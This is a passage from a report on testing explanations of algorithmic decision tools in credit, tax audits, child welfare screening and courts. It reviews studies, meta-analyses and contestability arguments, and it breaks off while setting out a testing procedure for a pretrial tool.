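The tools suggested an average of 8 changes per person for the logistic regression, which would have been enough for 80 percent of applicants. They suggested an average of 62 for XGBoost, which would have been enough for only 36 percent. One tool reached 98 percent on XGBoost, but it needed 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes suggested for XGBoost were outside the range that people in the data had achieved in a year.

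For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the four inputs the same company had given as reasons for the rejection. Different companies' suggestions had even less in common. With XGBoost, two companies' suggestions for the same person had no overlap in 88 percent of cases. A borrower who tries to fix the problems listed in a notice may therefore work on the wrong things.

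Blattner and colleagues do not take this as an argument against complex models. Like most counterfactuals, the calculation also does not account for how inputs change together. It can underestimate the benefit of paying off a credit card, which improves several inputs at once, or overestimate it if the person uses a personal loan to do so.

### How close the credit study came to real notices

The tools were commercial products, but the models were stand-ins that had undergone far less testing and revision than the ones lenders use for real decisions. Every model also used the same 10 percent cut-off, and some of the 3,000 applicants were so far above it that no small change could have helped them.

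The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some input names from the companies. Nobody could translate the inputs into reason codes, so the study did not test the reasons people actually read. No applicants took part. Without ground truth, the researchers could show that one set of four inputs was better than another, but not that it was the best possible set. JPMorgan Chase, a lender, helped fund the project.

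Even so, the study shows that lenders can check an explanation method without knowing the correct explanation. The CFPB told lenders to validate these methods but set no procedure or accuracy threshold, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). Both of Blattner's tests would work on a deployed model, using data the lender already has.

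### Tax audits with a known answer

Stanford researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did have ground truth, from audits in which examiners go through a return line by line and record what the taxpayer should have reported. The IRS audits a random sample of returns this way each year. Random selection matters because ordinary audits concentrate on returns that already look suspicious.

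The researchers took one component of the total amount that taxpayers had under-reported and split it into the errors on individual lines. The total is a function of these errors, so they knew how much each line had contributed. They then applied methods that explain one case at a time to models of the total, and checked whether the explanations recovered the errors on each line. The tax-fraud prototype built on data from Buenos Aires had no comparable check.

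The explanations improved as the underlying model did, but even with a theoretically perfect model of the total, they did not accurately recover the risk on each line.

An explanation of a model's predictions can mislead an auditor even when the predictions are always right. Suppose that everyone who claims high business expenses hides $3,000 of income and overstates the expenses by $1,000, while everyone else reports correctly. A model that predicts $4,000 of misreporting for high expenses and nothing for low ones is always right. If the baseline is someone with low expenses, SHAP attributes the whole $4,000 to the expenses line, because that is the only input the model uses. An auditor who checks only that line will find the $1,000 overstatement and miss the $3,000 of hidden income.

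In symbols, let *m*ᵢ be the error on line *i* and φᵢ the SHAP share of that line, with a base value φ₀. For a perfect model,

$$\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = \text{total misreporting} = \sum_i m_i$$

The two sums are equal, but their individual terms may differ. A SHAP share measures how much the entry on a line contributes to the model's prediction of the total, and that total can include errors elsewhere on the return. The explanation in the example is faithful to the model, so a better explanation of the same model would not help the auditor.

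The researchers also tried estimating the risk on each line directly. In the example, one model would predict $3,000 of hidden income and another would predict $1,000 of overstated expenses. They concluded that direct estimates may be more accurate than explanations of the total, and that simple rules often miss the complexity of the risk. Training models to make direct estimates requires line-by-line results, which the IRS has from its random audits but an agency that records only the total would not have.

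### When inputs overlap

In the tax example, one line carried information about another. Inputs are often related in lending too, where a large loan usually comes with a high monthly repayment. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England used a simulation to test how such correlations affect explanations. They published it in June 2026 on the Bank's staff blog, which does not necessarily represent the Bank's views.

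They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one set and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a typical correlation of about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the true order of importance was known. They fitted four kinds of model to each set and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. Permutation importance shuffles an input's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies.

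They repeated this 500 times and compared each ranking with the true one for the top ten inputs, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between an input's true position and its position in the explanation, and *n* is the number of inputs. Identical rankings give 1, and completely reversed ones give −1.

All the methods had a ρ close to 1 when the inputs were independent, but when the inputs were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative. Swapping the first and fifth of ten correctly ranked inputs lowers ρ to about 0.8 and drops the most important factor from a list of four reasons. Swapping the first with the eighth and the second with the fifth lowers ρ to about 0.3 and makes two of the four reasons wrong. In many of the simulation runs, one of the three most important inputs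 dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

However, Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. Suppose that only loan size affects the risk of default, and that a large loan adds 20 points to it. Large loans nearly always come with high repayments, so a model could assign all 20 points to the loan, or 10 to the loan and 10 to the repayment, and make almost the same predictions. SHAP would attribute 20 points to the loan and none to the repayment in the first model, and 10 to each in the second. Both results would be faithful to their models, but the second would count as an error in the simulation.

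The results therefore combine errors by the models with errors by the explanation methods. Carmichael and Scheirer avoided this by comparing explanations with the known terms of the model itself. Cickovic and Serafino could do something similar for their linear regression, because its coefficients can be read directly. If SHAP's ranking matched the coefficients but not the original formula, the error would come from the model.

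Correlation between inputs can also distort an explanation of a fixed model. SHAP software that treats inputs as independent will combine a large loan with a tiny repayment, although no such loan exists in the data. A flexible model's prediction for that combination is arbitrary because it was trained on no such loans, but the prediction still affects the share assigned to each input. Some versions of SHAP account for correlations, but Cickovic and Serafino consider them too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many inputs.

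The simulation gives lenders reason not to treat a notice as an account of why people default. It is more directly relevant to auditors, who do want to know what lies behind the outcome. It also bears on discrimination, because an explanation may correctly name rent history as the reason without revealing that rent history stands in for something else. The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

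### Does grouping the inputs solve the problem?

Cickovic and Serafino recommend explaining groups of related inputs instead of single ones, as does FinRegLab. This works in the loan example, where a group called "size of the loan" gets 20 points from either model, however the model divides them between the loan and the repayment. Grouping also suits the notices, since lenders already combine inputs into reason codes.

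Grouping helps less if inputs in different groups are correlated. Income affects both how much people borrow and whether they pay on time, so a model can still shift points between "debt" and "payment record". Cickovic and Serafino note that finding sensible groups among many correlated inputs can become a research project in itself. Their simulation did not test grouped explanations, so it does not show how much grouping would have improved agreement.

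Grouping inputs can also hide their effects. If a high card balance adds 6 points of risk and a high credit limit removes 6, the group "credit card use" gets a share of 0, although both inputs affected the score. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. Separate groups for payments and balances would not show that the combination mattered. But FinRegLab also warns that if lenders disclose the combination, borrowers might pay down their mortgage first and fall behind on other loans.

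The result can also depend on whether the lender groups inputs before or after running SHAP. Suppose that 30 points of risk arise only if three inputs occur together. If SHAP is run on the three separately, each gets 10 points, and a group of two gets 20 when the lender adds up their shares. If the lender combines the two into a single input first, SHAP splits the 30 points between two inputs instead of three, and the group gets 15. Neither calculation is wrong, so the lender has to choose one and use it for everyone.

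Mistakes are harder to find when a notice names a broader group of factors. One purpose of the US notices is to help people correct errors in their credit reports. Someone with a false record of a payment 90 days late will struggle to find it if the notice gives only "payment history" as the reason. A lender could name the group and then list the entries in it that contributed most. This would bring back some of the disagreement between tools, but the applicant would have specific entries to check.

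## Child welfare screening: what caseworkers do with scores and explanations

Child welfare workers see a risk score while they are still deciding what to do about a family, whereas a rejected borrower reads the lender's reasons after the decision. Researchers have recorded how these workers talk about the scores and asked them which kinds of explanation they would find helpful.

### From a phone call to an investigation

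When a teacher, nurse or neighbour reports suspected abuse or neglect, the county's child welfare agency either investigates the family ("screens in" the report) or records the report without investigating ("screens out"). According to *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), US agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018, investigated 56 percent of them, and found abuse or neglect in about one in six of the investigated cases.

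Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was the first to use a predictive tool for this decision. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, uses county records to score reports from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. State law requires an investigation of every report of physical or sexual abuse, so screeners use the tool only for other reports, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. These make up about 82 percent of all reports, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023).

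Screeners do not always see the score. If it is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects no investigation. A family with a score of 10 gets the low-risk default if the youngest child is 7, but no default if the youngest is 6. An explanation of the score alone would not show how the child's age affects the default. Supervisors can override the default. The investigators who visit a family never see the score.

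Allegheny County says on its website that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is in use. In 2024 the county listed Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas as users of similar tools. The federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in 2026 on opportunities for such tools, according to the think tank FREOPP.

### A score without reasons

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 real reports. Most studies of these tools analyse records or interview staff afterwards. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Teams with access discussed the family's history and the new report, and reached an initial view before opening the score.

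The caseworkers got no explanation of the individual score. The screen showed the score on a dial, with a chart of the predicted removal rate at each score. Caseworkers had learned in a three-hour training session that the score was based on past child welfare reports and public benefits records, not on the content of the new report. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used.

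Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was unsure about a complicated case learned nothing from an 8. They discussed the scores but not the removal rates on the same screen. Children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, and those with scores below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance, so an 8 meant the risk was low. The percentage alone would not have settled the decision, because the teams had no agreed level of risk above which to investigate.

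Caseworkers did not question scores that matched their team's view. When a score differed, they usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. For example, one team screened out a report of neglect with a score of 19 because the child had food and soap and had eventually made it home from school.

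Caseworkers were right that the tool could not read the new report, but some of their other explanations were wrong. One caseworker suggested that a score was low because the family's only record was a drink-driving charge. The Douglas tool did not use parents' criminal records, although the teams could see them. A list of the score's inputs could have corrected this mistake.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. A 16 led one team to take unexplained cuts more seriously, and a 20 led another to pass on an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues already investigating the family. The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions. If *p* is the probability of an investigation and *s* the score, they estimated

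$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - 0.02\,s$$

where *a* is a constant. The standard error of the 0.02 was 0.04, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide. For a report scoring ten points higher than another, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 60 percent lower to 80 percent higher. A missing association also says little about influence, which requires a comparison of teams with and without the score. The larger trial that produced these recordings made this comparison. As Eiermann and colleagues report, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

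The meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool, which the county has since updated. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them but didn't know what the researchers wanted to find out.

### Scores can still change what happens to children

Two larger trials measured decisions and their consequences. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether teams could consult a score for 4,681 reported families. According to the Allegheny County summary of their Colorado trial, the score halved the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates and reduced the gap in hospital stays for injuries by 56 percent.

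*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Little changed for children at lower risk. This fits the transcripts, where only high scores changed decisions, but the effect in Northampton was large enough to alter outcomes. Both trials compared having a score with not having one, so they do not show whether an explanation would help.

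During the first year of Allegheny's screening tool, a software fault showed some screeners incorrect scores. A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, found that the screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones on the screen. The screeners had other information about the families and evidently relied on it. An explanation might have exposed the fault sooner or made a wrong score more convincing, but the study could not test this because the screeners had no explanations.

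Supervisors in Allegheny also overrode about a quarter of the high scores that called for an investigation, according to an early study in the same summary. The researchers thought staff distrusted the tool partly because they did not know why it rated a case as high-risk. In Catalonia, by contrast, prison staff change fewer than 5 percent of RisCanvi's results.

### Five kinds of explanation in Larimer County

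Zytek and colleagues spent a year working with 19 screeners and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a model with 461 inputs. Three teams first reviewed past cases with only the score. They tended to ignore it when it disagreed with their judgement, and one team wished it knew "how we got to the score".

The researchers then designed five displays:

- a list of the factors that raised or lowered this child's score, calculated with SHAP
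- a "sandbox", where workers could change up to four factors and see the new score, or see the effect of reversing each yes-or-no factor
- the histories of similar children
- a ranking of the factors that matter most to the model overall
- the typical characteristics and removal rate of past children with a given score

The screeners objected to the display of similar cases because their agency discourages basing a decision on another family's history. Zytek and colleagues left it out of the user study, in which 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists worked on up to seven cases each. The table shows how often participants called each remaining display helpful.

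| Display | Screeners, 73 case analyses | Others, 75 case analyses |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list for this child | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past children with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Factors important overall | 0% | 0% |

The SHAP list had an advantage because its page opened first and the screeners had little time. More importantly, these findings are opinions. Participants decided whether to investigate, but the descriptions of abuse were real while the factors came from simulated data, so the decisions could not be checked against a true outcome. Nobody in the user study worked with the score alone, either. The fraud analysts also valued explanations that did not improve their decisions.

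The reason screeners gave most often for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. That is a poor reason to rely on a tool meant to catch what people miss. However, screeners said the score had influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" in only 15.6 percent of cases, compared with 46.4 percent for the other participants. One of the other participants deferred to the model after failing to understand the case description.

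Even a simple model produced confusing explanations. The Larimer model adds up weighted inputs. If SHAP treats those inputs as independent, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where *w*ᵢ is the input's weight, *x*ᵢ its value for this child and *x̄*ᵢ its average. In one example from Larimer, two earlier reports lowered a child's score because the average child had more. Suppose each report adds 1 point and the average is four. The two reports then get a share of −2, and the screen lists them as protective. Compared with a child who has no earlier reports, they would get +2 and count as a risk. A screener who sees the first result may think the model considers reports to the agency a good sign.

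One participant did not believe the display when it listed missing birth dates for two parents as protective. Perhaps dates are more often missing for families the agency hardly knows, whose children are also removed less often. The SHAP list may have described the model correctly, but it gave the screener no usable reason. Zytek and colleagues conclude that understandable inputs may matter more to these users than a simple model. They shortened the list to ten factors by default and merged overlapping ones, such as a child's age in years and the yes-or-no entries for each age group.

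### Ten ideas for the Allegheny screen

Allegheny's screeners had used their tool for years without knowing which data it used or how it weighted them. Some had tried to find out by rerunning it with slightly different information. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible changes with 12 screeners and supervisors there, though not everyone had time to discuss all ten. The table covers the five changes for which the researchers counted favourable answers.

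| Idea | Workers who expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Adjust which factors or people the score includes | 8 of 8 |
| Show factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| Show what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their past decisions | 4 of 6 |

Two other ideas concerned uncertainty. Most workers found a curve of possible scores unhelpful. Some would have looked only at its peak, and others distrusted the tool for reasons the curve did not address. They responded better to a warning that a case was unusual, with the reasons listed, because it matched their idea of uncertainty as missing information. The remaining three ideas were meant to prompt discussion of the questions workers might ask the tool, the kind of risk it predicts, and how to measure good decisions.

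Comparisons with similar cases drew some of the same objections as in Larimer. One supervisor said, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Others feared that the comparisons would entrench existing biases, although supporters thought they could make decisions more consistent. Two workers rejected feedback on their own decisions because they worried that managers would use it against them and did not feel responsible for what happened to a case after it left the call centre.

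Kawakami and colleagues collected only opinions. The workers saw sketches or heard descriptions of ideas rather than working software, and the researchers did not measure whether any of the ideas would improve decisions.

### What workers asked for

Screeners wanted to know what the tool had left out, which SHAP cannot show. If a caller describes a new injury and the model does not use the call as input, the injury gets no share of the score and does not appear in SHAP's list of factors. The county could list the missing information by hand and show it beside the score, but none of the studies tested such a list during real decisions. Douglas County covered part of this in its training, yet caseworkers still misunderstood which records the tool used.

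Workers also wanted to see the records behind each factor. One pointed out that the fourth report about a mother might concern the same incident as the first three, or come from a feud between neighbours who keep reporting each other. A screener who knows only that four reports raised the score can't tell these situations apart. Linking to the reports would help, and it requires no new explanation method.

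The most popular request in Allegheny was control over the inputs. Workers wanted to leave out dead relatives, people no longer in the child's life, or a father's prison sentence from ten years ago. Larimer's sandbox came closest to this, but screeners there rarely found it helpful. The two results do not contradict each other, because the sandbox changed factors rather than removing people. They are still a reason to test a working version before relying on enthusiasm for a sketch. Workers who can adjust the score could also make it match a decision they have already reached. The Allegheny workers suggested showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores and requiring a written reason for each change.

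Larimer's screeners asked what could be changed about a child's situation to reduce the risk. The sandbox, which reruns the model with a changed input, could not answer this because the model had not learned what causes removals. The screeners worried that colleagues might take the sandbox's results as advice, much as the judges who saw counterfactuals mistook them for facts about the defendant.

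Some of the disagreement with the score comes from what it predicts. Kawakami and colleagues asked five Allegheny workers about this, and all five felt that the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they were assessing. Screeners think mainly about whether a child is safe now, while the tool estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. Allegheny County's website obscures this difference by describing the score as the likelihood of "harm", which children can suffer without a judge removing them. Even a faithful list of the factors behind the score would explain the risk of removal, not the child's current safety. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that workers were unsure how to combine the two kinds of risk, and describes early work with them on training materials.

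## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main tests of explanations in the six cases. The COMPAS case and the credit and tax case have two rows each because researchers ran two kinds of test in both. "Known answer" means ground truth for the explanation itself, so a record of which payments were fraudulent does not count.

| Case | Tool | Data | Users | Known answer | Compared with score alone | Result |
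|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, computed tests | Stand-ins | Real, most answers missing | None | Yes, on readable stand-ins | No | SHAP close to the truth, LIME often not |
| COMPAS data, lay estimates | Stand-in | Real, most answers missing | Lay people | No | Yes | No gain in accuracy |
| PSA | Real formula, realistic matrix | Real cases, partly altered | Eight judges | Yes, public formula | Only before and after | Judges misread the counterfactuals |
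| RisCanvi | Proposed replacement | Real | None | No | No | Sample SHAP charts that no staff tried |
| Fraud review | Deployed tool | Real past payments | All three analysts | No | Yes | No better decisions |
| Credit denials | Stand-ins | Real credit records | None | No | No | Some SHAP tools found relevant inputs, LIME rarely did |
| Tax audits | Researchers' models | Real audits | None | Yes, line by line | No | Explanations missed the risk on each line |
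| Child welfare | Model the county was introducing | Real reports, simulated factors | 13 screeners | Yes, the model's weights | No | Screeners liked the SHAP list, decisions unchecked |

No case had both a known answer and a separate group that saw only the score. The fraud experiments came closest to real work, but nobody checked which of the three methods described the merchant's model correctly. The explanations' lack of effect could mean that they were false, that they were true but didn't help, or that the test was too small to detect a benefit.

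### Three possible reasons for the weak results

Unfaithful explanations are a problem in lending, where LIME's lists for complex models were hardly better than random ones. They can't be the problem in the PSA case, because the counterfactuals follow exactly from a public formula. In Larimer County, even a correct list could mislead screeners by presenting earlier reports to the agency as protective.

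The fraud experiment is also evidence, though weaker, that poor faithfulness was not the main obstacle. If it had been, random inputs should have led to larger losses than real explanations, and they did not. But all three methods may have described the model badly, and with about 75 frauds per arm, the experiment could have been too small to detect a difference. In the tax case, a faithful explanation of a perfect model could still direct an auditor to the wrong line.

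Another possibility is that people cannot use the explanations. The judges misunderstood the ones they were given. Górski describes a similar mismatch for lawyers, who are used to facts, chains of argument and evidence. In one line of research, they instead received text passages in which an AI system had marked the fragments that mattered most for its classification.

The fraud analysts could tell real explanations from placebos, but they seem to have learned little new from the real ones. In Douglas County, by contrast, a list of inputs could have corrected a caseworker's mistake about which records the tool used. The cases suggest that a list of influential inputs helps little when the user has already studied those inputs. They do not show that professionals cannot use explanations at all.

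The third possible reason is that the samples were small and the displays were poor. Eight judges and three analysts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The judges saw only one basic display, and the six cases cannot show whether a better one would have worked. Experiments with more participants can at least show whether the small samples missed a large effect.

### What larger numbers show

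Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each, people made yes-or-no judgements, and Haag compared the average accuracy of the groups. The effect size is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanation} - \text{mean accuracy of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

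If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of one point.

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. In experiments with 4,589 participants, people who had an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help, with an average effect of 0.52, but that figure includes the benefit of the prediction. When the comparison was with people who saw only the prediction, the average effect was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) across 7,706 participants. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person with only the prediction about 52.5 percent of the time.

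Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using criteria such as whether researchers had assigned participants at random. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not statistically significant), 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The estimate for counterfactuals is imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag did not compare good and bad displays of the same type, so it remains unknown whether better displays would help.

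These results weaken the argument that small samples have hidden a large benefit. They also show that a small benefit is hard to detect. An experiment needs about 1,900 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The lay experiment on the COMPAS data had about 93 per group, which gives the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4.

The effect of explanations also differs between tasks, which the average does not show. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Haag summarises, people judged whether a meal's fat content was above a limit. Those who saw similar meals as an explanation were better at noticing wrong predictions. In an investment game by Bauer and colleagues, LIME explanations sometimes made people rely too much on wrong predictions about whether a borrower would repay. Haag suggests that an explanation has to fit the task. This is plausible,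 but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

Most of the tasks were also unlike official work. Participants judged beer reviews, for instance, or answered law school questions. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people saw several kinds of help, as the merchant's analysts did, because practice can affect the results. So although the meta-analysis adds evidence from many more people, it provides less evidence than the fraud experiments about trained staff using a deployed tool.

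Average accuracy can also rise while people with wrong scores do worse. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 people. Officials accept 70 percent of its right answers and reject 60 percent of its wrong ones, so they decide 56 + 12 = 68 cases correctly. An explanation makes them more trusting, so they accept 75 percent of the right answers but reject only 55 percent of the wrong ones. They then decide 60 + 11 = 71 cases correctly but catch one fewer error. Haag describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations improved performance and made people more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether or not the explanations were accurate.

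### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, searched titles and abstracts for work on explainable AI and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 contained phrases that suggested a test with people, such as "user feedback". The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

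The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" before "test", "trial" or "interview", but not before "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a common phrase in this field. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five tested methods on users. By either count, most papers on explanation methods do not show that the methods help people.

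Many of the tests with people also reveal little. Some asked participants only whether they found something explainable, yes or no, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Haag's search points to the same weakness. Of the first 221 papers checked in full, Haag excluded 27 because they had no user study and 83 because they did not measure how well people did the task.

### What the law demands and what researchers have tested

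The tests in the six cases mostly check whether the stated reasons match a model and whether professionals make better decisions. The credit study comes closest to the European court's demand for an explanation of what a company "actually applied", but it used stand-in models and didn't cover the step in which a lender turns inputs into the wording that borrowers read. The fraud experiment measured the merchant's losses, which don't show whether a customer whose payment an analyst declined could object successfully.

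*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) compares explanation methods with legal requirements on paper, ranking them by how well their properties match what the Act requires. A legal expert classified the requirements. Such a ranking can rule out methods that produce the wrong kind of information, but it cannot show whether a rejected applicant would understand the explanation.

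None of the studies in the six cases gave affected people a file containing an error and measured whether an explanation helped them find and contest the error. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, also found no study of how an AI-assisted process in UK justice had affected the people whose cases went through it. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Yurrita objected that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves instead of relating them to the right to contest a decision.

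Some researchers have asked affected people how well they understand a decision system, but this is a weak substitute for a test, because a high rating does not show that someone could spot a mistake. In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 participants rated their understanding of a system before and after getting explanations. Only 4 said beforehand that they did not understand it well, and those who claimed a high understanding differed in how much detail they could give.

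Contesting a decision also requires different information from improving one's chances next time. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose default risk is above 10 percent, and a false record of a late payment raises an applicant's risk from 8 to 12 percent. The lender could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have led to approval, and she would look for a better-paid job instead of checking her payment record. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own, which would help this applicant if she already suspected the payment record.

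Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a broader argument. In the loan example, the lender rejects an applicant because the model's estimate *p̂*, based on the recorded data *x̃*, is above the cut-off τ. By the lender's own standard, that is a mistake if the true risk *p*, given the correct data *x*, is not above the cut-off:

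$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \quad\text{but}\quad p(x) \le \tau$$

LIME and counterfactuals describe how the model's estimate changes for cases near the one being explained. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved a rejected applicant's chances, which seems absurd. This suggests that the model is wrong about some similar applications, but the error may affect only larger loans, and the rejection may still be correct.

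Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would give a decision-maker reason to reverse a decision:

- incorrect data about the person, such as the false late payment
- conflicting results from equally well-supported models, as when 14 of 78 systems would rate a Catalan inmate differently
- relevant facts the tool ignored, such as a new injury that a caller reports to a child welfare agency

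They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. The evidence they name does not include a list of influential inputs, but a borrower could still use one to decide which record to check first. Such a list might therefore help people contest decisions, and researchers could measure how well it does so.

A good explanation doesn't help someone get an error corrected if they have nowhere to appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes five kinds of barrier to contesting a decision and finds that research and regulation concentrate on just one of them, not knowing why the decision was made.

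### When fewer appeals are good news

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none.

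On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Participants leaned towards appealing in either case, but less strongly with an explanation. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without one, 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly because people felt respected by the court.

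Earlier work also links explanations to perceived fairness. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap.

A lower intention to appeal can be reasonable. In group workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant said that people need an explanation to appeal, and another said that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Someone who learns that a decision was correct saves time and money by not appealing. But the Dublin groups, as the press release describes them, differed in the explanation they got, not in whether the decision was right, so the results cannot show whether explanations discouraged justified appeals or hopeless ones.

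An example shows why this matters. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong. If *W* is the number of wrong decisions and *a* the share of them that people appeal, the number of errors nobody challenges is

$$\text{unchallenged errors} = W\,(1-a)$$

The table compares no explanation with two invented ones, one that reassures everybody equally and one that helps people recognise errors.

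| Explanation | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | All appeals | Unchallenged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Reassures everybody | 40 | 360 | 400 | 60 |
| Helps people recognise errors | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth, so they save the court the same amount of work. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring one leaves ten more errors unchallenged, while the other leaves 30 fewer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), which reviews claims from 175 articles, asks researchers to specify who benefits from an explanation. The total number of appeals measures the benefit to the court, but researchers can measure the benefit to people with wrong decisions only by counting those people's appeals separately.

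## How to test an explanation before a tool is used and while it is in use

To count the appeals against wrong decisions, testers must know which decisions were wrong, and nobody knows that yet in a live case. Testers can instead use closed cases whose outcomes they know, or plant errors in a record themselves. A full procedure has eight steps, which are illustrated here with an invented tool.

Suppose a county wants to buy a pretrial tool that uses 40 entries in court and jail records to estimate the percentage chance that a person will miss a court date if released. The tool recommends release without conditions if this score is below 20, release with supervision if it is from 20 to 39, and a detention hearing if it is 40 or higher. The screen shows each score beside the four entries that raised it most, according to SHAP.

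### 1. Name the decision, the reader and the purpose

At the first hearing, the judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. The judge needs to know when to set the score aside. A defence lawyer with ten minutes to read the file needs to find any wrong entries, and the defendant wants to know what counted against them. The county should write down a separate claim for each reader, such as "lawyers find more wrong entries with the list than without it".

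*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide from the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan US organisation, advises agencies to decide before buying AI how large an improvement would justify the cost, and to compare AI with the best other use of the same money. Alternatives to an explanation include giving lawyers all 40 entries on paper or buying a simple points table instead of the tool.

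### 2. Secure access to the exact version

The county needs the version of the tool it will use, with its inputs, cut-offs, treatment of blank entries, any local rules that override the score, and the reference cases that SHAP uses. Testers should then rerun about a thousand old cases and compare the results with the live system's. This would catch mismatches like the one between RisCanvi's documents and its code.

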